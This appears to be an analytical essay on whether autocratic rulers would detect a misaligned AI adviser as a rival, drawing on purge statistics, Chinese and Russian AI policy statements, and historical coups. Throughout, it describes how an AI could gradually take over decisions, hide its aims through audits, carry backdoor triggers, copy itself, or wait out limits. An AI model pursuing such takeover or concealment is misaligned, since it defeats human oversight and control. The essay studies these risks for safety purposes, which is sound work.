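Watching engineers could expose a plot among them, but it would help much less against a misaligned AI system, because the secret police would have no meetings to bug and no payments to trace. They could still extract a confession, as North Korea's security ministry says it did from Jang Song Thaek. The ruler might then punish an innocent engineer and keep using the system.

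Suppose a ruler thinks there is an 8 percent chance that a system secretly serves some person or company, and a 2 percent chance that it pursues goals nobody intended. Investigators who would uncover nine plots in ten search the engineers' homes and find nothing. The two chances are now:

Secret plot: 0.8 / (0.8 + 2 + 90) ≈ 0.9 percent

Unintended goals: 2 / (0.8 + 2 + 90) ≈ 2.2 percent

The ruler has good reason to feel safer, since the total danger has fallen from 10 percent to about 3 percent. But the chance of unintended goals has not fallen, and it now makes up about 70 percent of the remaining danger.

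It can also be hard to tell whether anyone intended what a system does. Schneier (2026) drew attention to the AI company Hirundo's tests of Qwen3-Coder, an Alibaba coding model. Hirundo found that the model was 19 percent more likely to produce a hackable app when the request named an American defense contractor instead of a Chinese one. Apps for a Hong Kong democracy group were 28 percent more likely to let any user read everyone else's secrets. Both gaps disappeared after Hirundo removed what it calls the model's alignment with the Chinese Communist Party.

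This could be deliberate sabotage or a side effect of training the model to follow the party line. Hirundo has a commercial interest in the result, and Schneier wanted more details of how it had removed the bias. But Hirundo found the pattern by testing the model, without questioning anyone at Alibaba, and the same test would have worked whether or not anyone had planned the pattern.

A ruler who suspects a human plot might therefore discover a misaligned system by accident, if the suspicion leads to tests of the software. Davidson and colleagues recommend auditing models, their training data and their code for secret loyalties, and buying critical systems from several independent suppliers. Unlike exit bans and cheap mortgages, both measures might also expose goals that nobody intended, though a system able to hide its aims could pass an audit.

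The reported Russian and Chinese measures aim to control people, although governments have little reason to publicize any tests of their software. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, warns in GZERO Media's *Can the US beat China at AI?* that China may be dangerously overconfident about its ability to control the technology. A government that firmly controls its AI companies could easily assume that it also controls the AI itself.

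A ruler who correctly suspected the people behind an AI system could still be wrong about who would end up in power. Davidson and colleagues consider plotters who use AI systems without realizing that the systems are misaligned. The plotters' coup might succeed, but only until the systems took power from them.

Suspicion of foreigners could make the problem worse too. A ruler alarmed by the June cutoff might switch to a system built at home, which neither Washington nor any other foreign government could turn off. But the switch would also remove an outside company that might notice the system misbehaving and shut it down.

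The people most likely to notice unintended behavior are the engineers whom the ruler already suspects. If an engineer reported that the system had started to favor certain officials, and nobody could find out why, it would look a lot like sabotage. In a regime that punishes saboteurs, the engineer would be safer keeping quiet.

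## The case that rulers already regard AI as a possible rival

A ruler who already expected AI systems to seek power would depend less on an engineer's warning. A ruler who thinks any advanced AI system might be dangerous can suspect one even if it has no following in the army and no foreign allies. Since the lack of such support is no evidence of whether an AI system is a threat, the ruler's judgment depends on how likely the threat seemed beforehand. On this view, rulers already rate that likelihood as high, because governments are now familiar with the idea of AI taking power.

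### China's official warnings

The best evidence comes from China. In September 2024, TC260, a committee that writes the country's cybersecurity standards, published the *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0*, a catalogue of AI risks and remedies. It includes the risk of AI acquiring outside resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware, "seeking for external power, and attempting to seize control from humans". A ruler could accuse a disloyal minister of the same pursuit of resources, power and control.

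The takeover warning comes last in the framework's list of risks, after officials leaking secrets by typing them into AI services, foreign states cutting off the supply of chips, and changing attitudes to childbirth. China Media Project, a research group that follows the Chinese press, calls the takeover scenario a "final flourish" and describes the framework as a roadmap or even a wishlist, without the force of law.

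The second version, released on September 15, 2025, kept the warning and gave loss of control more weight. In *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, an article in the state newspaper China Daily, Jiang (2025) quotes the drafters as saying that sudden leaps in intelligence could create "risks of vying with humanity for control". They attributed the update to AI breakthroughs that had been "beyond expectation". Loss of control is at the top of a new appendix on principles for trustworthy AI, according to Sheehan and Singer (2025) in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*. The drafters want people to keep the final say at critical stages of an AI system, and they suggest circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

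One objection is that experts wrote all this, not rulers. The acknowledgments list research labs, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. The document covers nearly thirty risks. Sheehan and Singer also note that China's binding rules on AI have so far mainly concerned politically sensitive content. If the regime's main worry is what chatbots tell the public, it still sees the threat as coming mostly from people.

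But the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's most powerful internet regulator, guided the experts' work. It also oversees online censorship, and it allowed the warning to appear in both versions. It released the second version during a domestic cybersecurity week rather than at the United Nations meetings a week later, so that version was not aimed mainly at foreigners. The framework is therefore good evidence that the idea of AI seeking power has reached the Chinese bureaucracy, but much weaker evidence of what China's leader thinks of it.

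### Xi Jinping on loss of control

Xi has since raised the subject himself, in his keynote address at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17, 2026. According to *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, he asked "How to ensure security when algorithm is part of decision making?" and called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI "always under human control". MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Xi as also saying in the speech that countries must constantly refine measures to "forestall loss of control".

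MIRI, an American nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, compiled its memo to show that Beijing is willing to cooperate, so it picked the most encouraging statements. The earliest warning about control in the memo is from 2023, when China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, compared AI to a runaway wild horse and said that mankind must be able to press a stop button.

In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of expert comments, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies says Xi's speech contained his first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. That partly answers the objection about experts. But Arcesati explains that "controllable" can mean several things in Chinese policy, including political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology. She doubts that the speech shows concern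 about misaligned AI as safety researchers use the term.

Two details suggest that Xi's worry might go further. He distinguished between inherent and secondary risks, which could mean that he was thinking of flaws in the models themselves. And the day before the speech, the party's top theory journal published an essay that seems to widen "human control" to include people keeping their own judgment and power. That comes closest to the danger for a ruler who relies on an AI adviser, because such a ruler could lose both without an armed attack.

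Xi also had diplomatic reasons to talk about safety. He was speaking as the host of a new international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group argues in the same collection that as Chinese models approach the frontier, Chinese leaders have more reason to show foreign audiences that they share those audiences' concerns. A leader who wanted other governments to join his organization would say that AI must stay under human control whether or not he feared it, so the statement is probably only weak evidence that Xi does.

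Xi's talks with Donald Trump have the same problem. China's readout of their meeting in Washington in September 2026 proposed that the two countries jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI, and misuse is something people do with a tool (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026). When the two leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Xi did speak of the technology itself. The state news agency Xinhua reported that he wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control" (quoted in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

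The more specific commitments are more informative because they deny AI a particular power. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. In November 2024 Xi had publicly agreed with Joe Biden that AI should not control nuclear weapons. A ruler who saw AI as a rival would certainly keep it away from the army, but so would a ruler who was only afraid that a malfunction might start a war.

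The terms of the Shenzhen agreement are also unclear. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that it appeared in no written statement after the talks. ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI.) Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. Liao fears that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. The machine might then in effect make every decision, even with a human involved in each one.

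### Putin and other autocrats

Vladimir Putin has focused more on the people behind the technology. At a conference in Moscow on November 26, 2026, he warned against letting foreigners press a "button" that makes everything stop working, which he said had already happened to Russia. According to TASS's *President Putin's key statements at AI Journey conference*, he thought it would be just as dangerous if they covertly used the software for their own interests. He added that a model trained on foreign values quietly instills them in millions of people. His remedy is Russian models trained on Russian data, but that would not stop a Russian model from pursuing goals nobody had intended.

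Putin came somewhat nearer to suspecting AI itself when he called for rules on what AI agents may not do without human supervision, but he also wanted liability insurance for their errors, according to Pravda.ru's *Humanoid robots perform ballet for Putin and Kazakh President Tokayev in Moscow* (2026). Such insurance covers mistakes and would do little against an AI that threatened his rule. RIA Novosti's *ИИ может стать еще более мощным оружием в руках человека, заявил Путин* (2026) reports that he said in the same speech that AI could become an even more powerful tool in human hands, for creation or for harm.

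Other autocrats have joined China's efforts without committing themselves to much. DW reports that Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela were among the 29 countries that signed the agreement to found Xi's new organization. According to China's foreign ministry, the leaders who spoke in Shanghai, including Kazakhstan's Kassym-Jomart Tokayev and Cambodia's Hun Manet, believe that AI "also poses potential risks", which could mean almost anything. Xi also promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training programs over five years, which a government might want even if it isn't worried about AI.

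The United Arab Emirates' plans for AI agents suggest that its government is confident it can stay in charge of them.

### Terror, loyalty and proof

Rulers may have better reasons to fear AI than their speeches suggest. One is Harari's point that terror doesn't work on algorithms. As the legal scholar Veitch (2025) explains in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, security officers can detain and threaten a human suspect to obtain a confession, but an AI agent has no body to lock up and no fear to exploit, and it can move to other computers or copy itself.

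Veitch adds that a ruler can't rely on an AI's devotion either. Strong states depend on people who will make sacrifices for the nation or the party, and an AI agent can only imitate that. Veitch therefore argues that "machine loyalty" would be "no loyalty at all" in human terms. Veitch expects authoritarian regimes to realize before long that their efforts to align AI with their own values can achieve little.

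That is a prediction, and Veitch names no ruler who has realized this. The argument about devotion is also weaker than it seems, because a ruler values a general's devotion mostly for making the general's behavior predictable. A system that behaved predictably without feeling anything would be just as useful to the ruler.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues the opposite, that AI supporters would be much easier to keep loyal than human ones. A regime could save a copy of a perfectly loyal model and keep the workforce loyal by regularly replacing its AIs with fresh copies. Leaders with loyal automated armies and bureaucracies could then rely on a far smaller coalition of human supporters, which would appeal strongly to an autocrat worried about insiders.

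The offer depends on the first copy being loyal. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a ruler has 500 officers, each with a 3 percent chance of being willing to join a coup, and that a coup needs 50 of them. If the officers decide independently, about 15 would be willing, and the chance of finding 50 is practically zero. If the ruler replaces them with 500 copies of one AI system, and there is a 3 percent chance that the original would turn on the ruler, the expected number of traitors is still 15, but there is now a 97 percent chance of none and a 3 percent chance of 500.

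Real officers watch each other and tend to change sides together, so the human army is less safe than this comparison suggests. Still, the ruler with the AI army has a much stronger reason to examine the original than to examine any single officer. The reason is how much the ruler is about to hand over, not any of the markers.

The researcher Carl Shulman argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2024 that AI could replace the soldiers and officials who help protect democracies from coups because they would refuse to take part. Once police and military power depends on AI, he says, governments need to be able to check that the systems would not join a coup or let anyone illegally reprogram them to do so.

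Shulman thought this was beyond anyone's ability at the time. Russia or China can't buy a large foreign software product and find every flaw in it. With an AI model, its makers or a saboteur could also train it to behave normally until it receives a particular signal. Shulman imagined a contractor giving a code word, after which the US military would work for Google or Microsoft.

He suggests some partial remedies. A detailed record of how a model was developed would give a saboteur more chances to make a mistake. A government with weaker AI could also use it to cross-examine a stronger system, because checking an argument is easier than producing one.

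Shulman is describing what governments should want, and most of the examples come from democracies. The code word is also the kind of human plot that the previous view already expects rulers to fear. But a dictator with an AI army would need the same proof, and has even fewer institutions to rely on if the army changes sides.

Shulman's prediction for autocracies is less comforting, because rulers might welcome AI systems that change their own beliefs. He imagines a ruling party that scores its members for loyalty and has an AI system raise the scores. The system might do this by making people, including future party leaders, believe the party line more sincerely. In Iran, he suggests, ruling clerics might notice that some AI systems weaken their users' faith while others strengthen it, and choose more of the faith-strengthening systems for everyone, including themselves. The clerics would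 correctly see that AI can change minds, but they would reject only the systems that made people doubt.

### From AI in general to the system on the ruler's desk

Most official warnings are about humanity losing control, which is different from a ruler losing office. Sheehan and Singer connect the two in describing the fear that AI could escape human "and therefore the party's" control. If AI escaped everyone's control, the party would lose control too, but an AI system controlled by an ambitious minister would still be under human control. A rule that people must keep the final say doesn't specify which people, and a ruler who approves whatever the system recommends would satisfy it.

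A ruler who fears AI in general may also make an exception for a system that has served well for years. Official safeguards make the exception easier to justify. Suppose a ruler believes that one advanced system in ten would seek power, and that circuit breakers and other controls would stop nine of every ten that tried. The ruler would then put the danger from the palace's own system at 1 percent, compared with 5 percent for each of the 100 senior aides in the earlier example. So a ruler could take warnings about AI seriously and still trust the system more than any of those aides.

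Whether that is reasonable depends on how well the controls work, and Ben Buchanan is concerned that China may be overconfident about its ability to control AI. If the controls stopped only half of the systems that sought power, the danger would be 5 percent, no lower than for the human aides.

TC260's first framework makes the general warning more relevant to a ruler by recommending emergency controls for AI systems in government departments. But whoever operates those controls needs to learn of problems from a source the AI system can't edit. The operator could also shut down much of the government at short notice, so a ruler might well find that official more alarming than the AI system.

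## What records of purges show about whom rulers suspect

Rulers' statements about AI are a poor guide to what would alarm them, but political scientists have collected a good deal of data on how rulers treat human subordinates. An AI system would give rulers little cause for alarm if they mostly react to a subordinate's personal characteristics, such as having a following or old friends among officers. But if they react to the power that comes with a post, a system that ran the defense ministry should worry them about as much as a defense minister does.

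### Founders and latecomers

Having belonged to the group that founded the regime is the marker with the best statistical support. Goldring and Matthews traced 572 members of 16 ruling bodies between 1922 and 2020. The bodies ranged in size from a four-member junta in Ecuador to the Soviet Politburo, which had 160 members over its lifetime. They counted a removal as a purge only if the person also lost every other leading post in the state, party and army. Rulers purged 46 of the 145 founders (31.7 percent) and 45 of the 427 people who joined later (10.5 percent).

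Founders might differ from latecomers in other ways, so Goldring and Matthews ran ten regressions that adjusted in various combinations for age, time in office, a military or security career and the type of regime. In all ten, founders had a clearly higher risk of being purged. The researchers had chosen the ruling bodies by hand, but the result held when they left out each body in turn, and it wasn't confined to a regime's early years. A career in the army or the security services made no statistically clear difference, though it should have if rulers simply feared people with guns.

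An AI system that a ruler buys twenty years into the regime can't be a founder. But founders worry rulers mostly because of the power they hold. They bargained for their offices, staffed their own ministries and know their fellow founders well. Latecomers get only as much power as the ruler gives them, usually after some screening for loyalty, and they inherit a ministry that somebody else designed.

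An AI system would start out like a latecomer, because the ruler decides what it may do. That might change if officials redesigned a ministry around it. The system would then have something close to a founder's control over how the ministry works, and few of the previous minister's people would remain to obstruct it.

Rulers also purged many people who were not founders. Founders made up 51 percent of the people rulers purged and 21 percent of those they spared, a likelihood ratio of about 2.5. This ratio is for being purged, not for being a rival, since rulers make mistakes. Subordinates who were not founders were safer, but still had about a one in ten chance of being purged.

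Punishments seem to depend on power too. Rulers executed 20 of the 45 latecomers they purged but only 2 of the 46 founders. They imprisoned half of the founders. Goldring and Matthews argue that killing a founder may convince the others that they are next, while a founder left free can plot revenge. In the 1970s Angola's president, Agostinho Neto, expelled his interior minister, Nito Alves, from the Politburo but left him free during an investigation. Alves attempted a coup, and his men killed seven hostages from the elite before it failed.

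A ruler who turned against an AI system would not risk creating a martyr. But the ruler could repeat Neto's mistake by removing the system from one ministry and leaving copies running in the others.

### The morning after a failed coup

Cabinets offer better evidence of how much posts matter. Laure Bokobza and four co-authors studied whom rulers remove after a failed coup. They explain in *The Morning After*, on the Journal of Politics Blog, that a failed coup makes a ruler insecure, because someone close has been disloyal, but also stronger, because the plot didn't work. Rulers replaced an extra 8 to 11 percent of the cabinet in the following year.

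The ministers most at risk of being purged held the defense and foreign affairs portfolios or had high rank, such as vice presidents and deputy prime ministers. Among them, those who were new to the post or didn't belong to the ruler's party faced the greatest risk. A loyal veteran with a minor ministry was no more likely to be removed than in an ordinary year.

Rulers were quicker to remove ministers without long service or party membership, whom Bokobza and colleagues call "blank cards". A newly installed AI system in the defense ministry would be a blank card in a strategic post, so this finding counts against the view that an AI system would go unwatched.

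Oswald, Walterskirchen and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of The Morning After*, reran the analysis, which covers more than 23,000 ministers in 115 autocracies from 1967 to 2016. They reproduced the original numbers exactly and then varied the methods. The findings about which ministers lose their posts held up throughout. The general rise in dismissals was a little less robust, and was no longer statistically significant when they combined the full set of controls with measures of coup-proofing, such as the number of armed forces a ruler keeps as a counterweight to the army.

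Oswald and colleagues also replaced actual coup attempts with an estimate of each year's coup risk, based mainly on how often and how recently a country had had coups. Higher risk was associated with more dismissals across years within a country, but not across years under the same ruler. They still call the original findings robust, while *The Morning After*, in the FLoRA Replication Atlas, records the outcome as "mixed".

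The weak result for coup risk may only mean that the estimate is crude, or it may mean that rulers react more to a plot they have just survived than to a slowly growing danger. An AI system that gradually took over a ruler's decisions would not attempt a coup, so the ruler would never get the warning that a failed one provides.

A failed coup by somebody else might even help the AI system. The ruler would probably replace the defense minister and keep the ministry's software. The new minister would know less about the ministry than the old one, so would have to rely on the software more.

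### How long ministers last

In most of the 15 African countries covered by *The Dictator's Inner Circle* (Francois, Rainer and Trebbi, 2014), ministers between 1960 and 2004 became more likely to lose their jobs the longer they served under the same leader. The risk typically rose by about 50 percent between the first year and the fifth, though in some countries it eventually fell again. Hardly any other kind of job follows this pattern. The leaders' own risk of losing power fell from about 17 percent in the first year to half that after ten years.

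Their explanation is that a minister needs connections inside the government to organize a coup, and that these build up over time, faster in an important ministry, such as defense or the treasury, than in a minor one, such as sports. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a coup takes 6 units of connections, and the defense minister gains 2 units a year while the sports minister gains 1. The defense minister could attempt a coup after three years and the sports minister after six. Each year the ruler checks who has reached 6 and dismisses them before they can act.

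The ruler stops suspecting ministers who no longer have a reason to rebel. A minister who staged a successful coup would give up a fairly secure ministry to lead a new regime, and new regimes are fragile. After a certain point, which Francois and colleagues call the "safe date", a minister would turn down the chance of a coup. That would explain why the risk of dismissal declines late in some ministers' careers.

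Francois and colleagues infer all this from the pattern of dismissals, since nobody can measure a minister's connections directly. The pattern also may not hold everywhere. Goldring and Matthews found no sign that time in office affected the risk of a purge in the 16 ruling bodies they studied.

The theory only partly fits an AI system. Like a minister, a system could become more powerful over time, as more offices came to depend on it. But the ruler in the model knows exactly how powerful each minister is. A real ruler can at least have the secret police watch whom a minister meets. To follow an AI system's growing power, someone would have to track which decisions each office had handed over to it, and the officials responsible might not want to report that.

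A minister becomes safe once he has a comfortable position to lose. That point wouldn't carry over to a misaligned AI, which might not value its position in that way. After ten years of good service, it could be as dangerous as on its first day and much better placed to do damage. A ruler used to human ministers might well stop suspecting it anyway.

### Striking when it is safe

Rulers are less likely to purge their militaries when a coup is more likely, according to *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* (Sudduth, 2016), which used data on military purges under 438 leaders in 111 countries between 1969 and 2003. Officers can usually see a purge coming and may stage a coup while they still can. When President Milton Obote of Uganda tried to undermine his army commander, Idi Amin, most of the army stood by Amin, who overthrew Obote in 1971.

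In Sudduth's model, officers compare their chance of a successful coup now with their chance later, once the purge has weakened them. A purge of size c divides the later chance by 1 + c. If p₁ is the chance now and p₂ is what the chance would be later without a purge, the largest purge the officers will put up with is:

c = p₂ / p₁ − 1

If the officers are disorganized and have a 10 percent chance of a successful coup this year, but would have a 30 percent chance next year, c is 2. The ruler can cut next year's chance by two-thirds, to 10 percent, without provoking a coup, because the officers would gain nothing by acting early. But if their chance is 30 percent in both years, c is 0, and the ruler leaves them alone because even a small purge would make it better for them to strike at once.

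Sudduth argues that officers are weakest just after a coup, when few people are ready to join another. The data fit this. Leaders who had seized power in a coup were most likely to purge the military at the start of their rule, while other leaders were least likely to do so then. Purges were also more common, and reached higher ranks, when the estimated risk of a coup was below its usual level for the country. This second finding isn't entirely separate evidence, because the risk estimate depends on how the leader came to power and how long ago.

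By the same reasoning, a ruler should limit an AI system early, before the government depends on it, but that is also when the system gives the ruler the least reason to worry. And a capable misaligned system, like the disorganized officers, might accept the limits and wait.

### Too useful to purge

A ruler can also tolerate a dangerous subordinate because nobody else can do the job. Goldring and Matthews (2023), in *Brothers in Arms No Longer*, studied 289 members of 32 ruling bodies that took power in coups between 1948 and 2000. They separated members who had recently held leadership posts in the armed forces or security services from civilians, and the coup's main organizers from everyone else. The table shows how many members of each group the new rulers purged.

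| | Main coup organizers | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Armed forces or security services | 14 of 82 (17 percent) | 4 of 114 (3.5 percent) |
| Civilians | 1 of 9 (11 percent) | 12 of 84 (14 percent) |

Rulers who took power in a coup rarely purged generals who had not organized it. Goldring and Matthews attribute this less to fear of retaliation than to rulers' reliance on military and security chiefs to run the government and deal with protesters and foreign enemies. Rulers purged the coup's armed organizers about five times as often, presumably because anyone who has overthrown one ruler might do it again. In Chile, General Augusto Pinochet expelled the air force chief, Gustavo Leigh, from the junta they had formed together, after rumors that air force officers wanted to make Leigh president.

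These figures rest on only 31 purges. The researchers had expected civilian organizers to be the most likely victims, since these are both disloyal and easy to replace, but rulers purged only one of the nine. Five of the nine were Czechoslovak communists, who had carried out an unusual coup led by civilians. Another was Hafizullah Amin in Afghanistan, who later had the president assassinated.

An AI system that ran surveillance or air defense would look most like the generals in the top right of the table, because it would help protect the ruler against outsiders and have no record of overthrowing anyone. If rulers treated it as they treated those generals, they would be quite unlikely to remove it, however powerful it became.

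Expertise protected civilian officials in Egypt as well. Ketchley and Wenig's *Purging to Transform the Post-Colonial State* (2023) traced 674 ministers and senior bureaucrats after Gamal Abdel Nasser's Free Officers overthrew the monarchy in July 1952. Officials with ties to the king and those of very high rank were the most likely to lose their posts, while experience and a university education made officials safer. The Free Officers had promised land reform and economic development, but they were mostly junior officers who had never run a ministry, so they needed some of the old regime's officials.

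Officials' risk of being purged depended on their ministry as well as on who they were. The risk was higher in the security ministries and in institutions at the heart of the old regime, and lower in specialized ministries such as those for the economy and education. Of the studies here, this one most clearly supports the idea that rulers react to positions. But it covers only one country after a revolution, when the new rulers had particular reason to fear the old regime's security officials.

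Officers who seized a heavily automated state would face a similar problem. They would have good reason to distrust an AI system that had served the ruler they overthrew, but they might be unable to pay salaries or collect taxes without it. The Free Officers could at least keep the economists and dismiss the courtiers, a choice the new rulers wouldn't have if a single system did both kinds of work.

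### Moving people around

A milder option is to move people before they become powerful. Using cabinet data for 1967 to 2020, Baturo and Olar (2026) calculate in *Reshuffles or Dismissals?* that in a typical year autocrats dismiss about one in seven of their top officials and move another one in seven to a post of similar rank. Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus is skilled at moving people. Of the eight chiefs of his security police between 1994 and 2020, only one retired. He made the others defense minister, ambassadors, heads of state companies or secretaries of the Security Council. Even when his officials failed to foresee the mass protests of 2020, he moved those responsible to other jobs.

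Officials who are frequently reshuffled have no time to build a power base, but they have good reason to stay loyal because they expect another job. Baturo and Olar found that rulers who relied on reshuffles lasted longer, while those who dismissed officials faced a higher risk of losing power. They adjusted for coups, institutions and other threats, but acknowledged that they can't prove the reshuffles were the cause, since secure rulers may find it easier to keep people on.

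Purge records are hard to interpret. Autocrats dismiss officials for old age, for policy failures or on a whim, so a dismissal often has nothing to do with suspicion. A ruler who does suspect someone may instead appoint that person ambassador to a pleasant country.

A ruler would probably struggle to reshuffle an AI system. Moving it from the interior ministry to the finance ministry would not separate it from any particular people, and a copy could stay behind. A ruler could get a similar effect by rotating competing systems from different suppliers. This would be expensive, since each ministry would have to adapt its work to a new system every few years, but autocrats already know the practice of rotation well.

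### Popularity, family and foreign contacts

The statistics are much less helpful on the other markers. None of these researchers measured popularity separately. Sudduth counted the removal of officers as a purge if, for example, the ruler felt threatened by their popularity with other members of the elite. Hafez al-Assad's removal of Syrian officers loyal to his brother Rifaat is one such case. Since popularity is part of the definition, the data can't show whether popular officers run a greater risk of being purged.

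Family ties can protect people as well as endanger them. Goldring and Matthews note that the Saudi leadership arrested Muhammad bin Nayef without provoking other relatives, and that executing him would have unsettled the whole royal family. Rulers may also do better by buying off a well-connected family than by attacking it. PoliSciData's *Why Dictators Reward Central Families* summarizes the argument, from research on Paraguay, that rulers favored such families with land, though these were local families and not members of the ruling coalition.

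Some individual cases suggest that rulers suspect people with foreign contacts. After Yugoslavia broke with the Soviet Union in 1948, Sreten Žujović, a member of the party leadership, tried to speak against Josip Broz Tito at a meeting of the Central Committee. His colleagues accused him of spying for the Soviets, and Tito had him imprisoned. But they accused him after he had openly opposed Tito, so the accusation may have been a way to discredit him rather than the reason for suspicion. The risk that foreign ministers face after failed coups could also reflect rulers' fear of foreign ties, or just the ministers' high rank.

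Personnel records are more direct evidence of what regimes wanted to know. Soviet officials had to fill in questionnaires about their class origins and any relatives abroad, and Iraq's Ba'th Party collected information on its members' families. In Egypt, the Free Officers placed their own people in the ministries to write secret reports on officials' loyalty and competence, and a 1952 decree set up seven purge committees. Such records show which traits interested a regime, but not how much each trait affected the ruler's decisions.

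Procedures for vetting officials would fit an AI system badly. It has no class origins, and the government would probably keep records on it with those for contracts and equipment, where the people who vet officials might never look. They would be more likely to open a file on the engineer who maintains the system.

### The purge of China's generals

Xi Jinping's recent purge of the military shows that the charges against an official are useful but limited evidence of a ruler's suspicions. On September 21, 2026, the Communist Party announced the expulsion of General Zhang Youxia, the country's most senior officer, and General Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff. According to Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military for serious discipline, law* (2026), investigators found that the two had "formed self-serving cliques", been disloyal to the party, and helped others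 win promotion in return for huge bribes. Mint's *China expels 2 top generals ‘disloyal’ to CCP* adds that they were accused of failing to supervise their subordinates and relatives.

Zhang's friendship with Xi and his military skill did not protect him from being purged. He had long been regarded as Xi's closest military ally, according to The Straits Times' *China expels two top generals from party and military, alleging disloyalty, corruption*, and their families had known each other since the revolution. Mint reports that Zhang and Liu were also the only members with combat experience on the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces.

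The charge of forming cliques fits what Goldring and Matthews found about founders. An officer who owes a promotion to Zhang might support him, so selling promotions gives a general an independent power base as well as money. But the party published these charges to justify the expulsions, as North Korea did with its charges against Jang Song Thaek. They may not include what first made Xi suspicious. Xinhua mentions no contacts with foreigners, which might mean there were none or the party preferred not to discuss them.

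It is also hard to say what distinguished Zhang and Liu from their colleagues, because so few colleagues are left. The Free Press Journal's *Xi Jinping Cleanses High Command* counts five removals from the seven-member commission formed in 2022, which leaves only Xi, its chairman, and Zhang Shengmin. A seat on the commission therefore predicts a general's fall about as well as any personal trait could. Xi may fear anyone in such a post, or nearly everyone who reached one may have paid for promotions and built a network on the way up.

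If Xi wanted to stop the sale of promotions, an AI system that assessed officers would be tempting. It would take no bribes, and officers wouldn't feel that they owed it a favor. But it would then influence who commanded the army, which is the power that let generals form cliques.

### A strategic post without personal ties

An AI system with that much influence over the army would hold a strategic position but have few personal ties, a combination that is rare among people. Officials seldom reach a strategic post without gaining friends and protégés, so the data contain few close comparisons, and the two best ones suggest opposite conclusions. A new defense minister from outside the ruler's party is in serious danger of being purged after a failed coup, but rulers hardly ever purge a general who took no leading part in the ruler's own coup.

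Timing may partly explain the difference. Bokobza and colleagues looked at the year after a shock, while Goldring and Matthews followed their generals through good years and bad. If so, a ruler would probably leave an AI system in place while things were calm and scrutinize it more after a shock. By then the system might be hard to replace, and the ruler would have to weigh the suspicion against the difficulty of running the army or the ministries without it.

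Purge records could also mislead when applied to AI. When a ruler dismisses a defense minister, the ruler takes back the powers of the office and can give them to someone else. But if an AI system does most of the minister's work, the ruler can dismiss one minister after another and the system will keep those powers. Each dismissal would still look in the data like a ruler guarding against a powerful subordinate.

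## Rivals whom rulers failed to suspect

Purge records leave out subordinates who moved against the ruler before they could be purged. Some of them had seemed harmless, so we can use their careers to test whether a dangerous person who lacks the usual markers of a rival escapes suspicion. If so, an AI system might escape it too.

### Two generals who seemed safe

In 1976 Pakistan's elected prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, had to choose a new army chief in a country with a history of coups. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, he rejected his advisers' suggestions and appointed Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, passing over seven generals with more seniority. Criterion Quarterly adds that none of the people Bhutto consulted is known to have recommended Zia. The outgoing chief, Tikka Khan, had recommended two others in writing.

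Bhutto's reasons for choosing Zia to lead the army are still not entirely clear, but most accounts suggest that Zia looked safe. The Los Angeles Times article *Career Soldier Zia Became One of Asia's Canniest Political Leaders* mentions Zia's apparent lack of political ambition. An American diplomat interviewed for ADST's *Sins of the Father* (2013) presumed that Bhutto wanted someone too junior and with too little prestige to run the army without him. Zia had also presided over the court martial of officers accused of plotting against the government in 1973, and his conduct there reportedly impressed Bhutto.

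The markers may even have worked against Bhutto. Brown Pundits' *Why did Bhutto Select Zia as Chief*, a blog post and a weaker source than the others, describes Zia's manner as obsequious and says that another candidate was considered politically unreliable because he had been close to an earlier military ruler, Ayub Khan. If that is right, Bhutto's screening for dangerous connections helped lead him to choose Zia, who later overthrew him.

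Zia seized power in July 1977, while Saudi mediators were trying to arrange a compromise between Bhutto and his opponents. He telephoned Bhutto to tell him, and reportedly kept calling him "sir" for days. His regime executed Bhutto in April 1979.

In hindsight, Bhutto's mistake was to judge Zia by his standing before the appointment. Command of the army gives even a junior general with no prestige both rank and prestige. There may also have been no plot to detect in 1976. According to the Los Angeles Times, Zia acted only after junior officers convinced him that using soldiers against rioters was endangering the unity of the army and the country. That account is favorable to Zia, but if it is even partly true, investigating his past would not have exposed him.

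Chile's elected president, Salvador Allende, had a clearer warning. Part of the military attempted a coup in June 1973 and failed. The army's commander, General Carlos Prats, supported the constitution and was the government's main support. According to *Chile*, a collection of articles about the Allende years, Prats resigned in August, the day after riot police fired tear gas at a protest by about 300 women, most of them officers' wives. Augusto Pinochet replaced him, and the coup came nineteen days later, according to The Week's *Pinochet's coup in Chile 50 years on*.

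Allende saw a general who professed loyalty and belonged to no faction. Rojas (1975) reports in *The murder of Allende*, a strongly partisan account, that Allende questioned Pinochet by telephone on September 7 and that Pinochet promised him "unconditional loyalty". On the same day, according to *Chile*, Admiral Merino gave the signal to launch the coup. The navy was the main force behind the coup, though Pinochet influenced the date. Investigating Pinochet's contacts in August might therefore have turned up very little, because others were doing most of the plotting.

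Inquirer's *Pinochet and Allende* quotes a writer on the plot who thinks Pinochet's isolation helped him. The writer describes him as aloof and shrewd, and says he sensed that he could impose his will because he was aligned with nobody. The newspaper also quotes the view that he knew his peers despised him, and that once in power he took care to eliminate anyone who could cause trouble.

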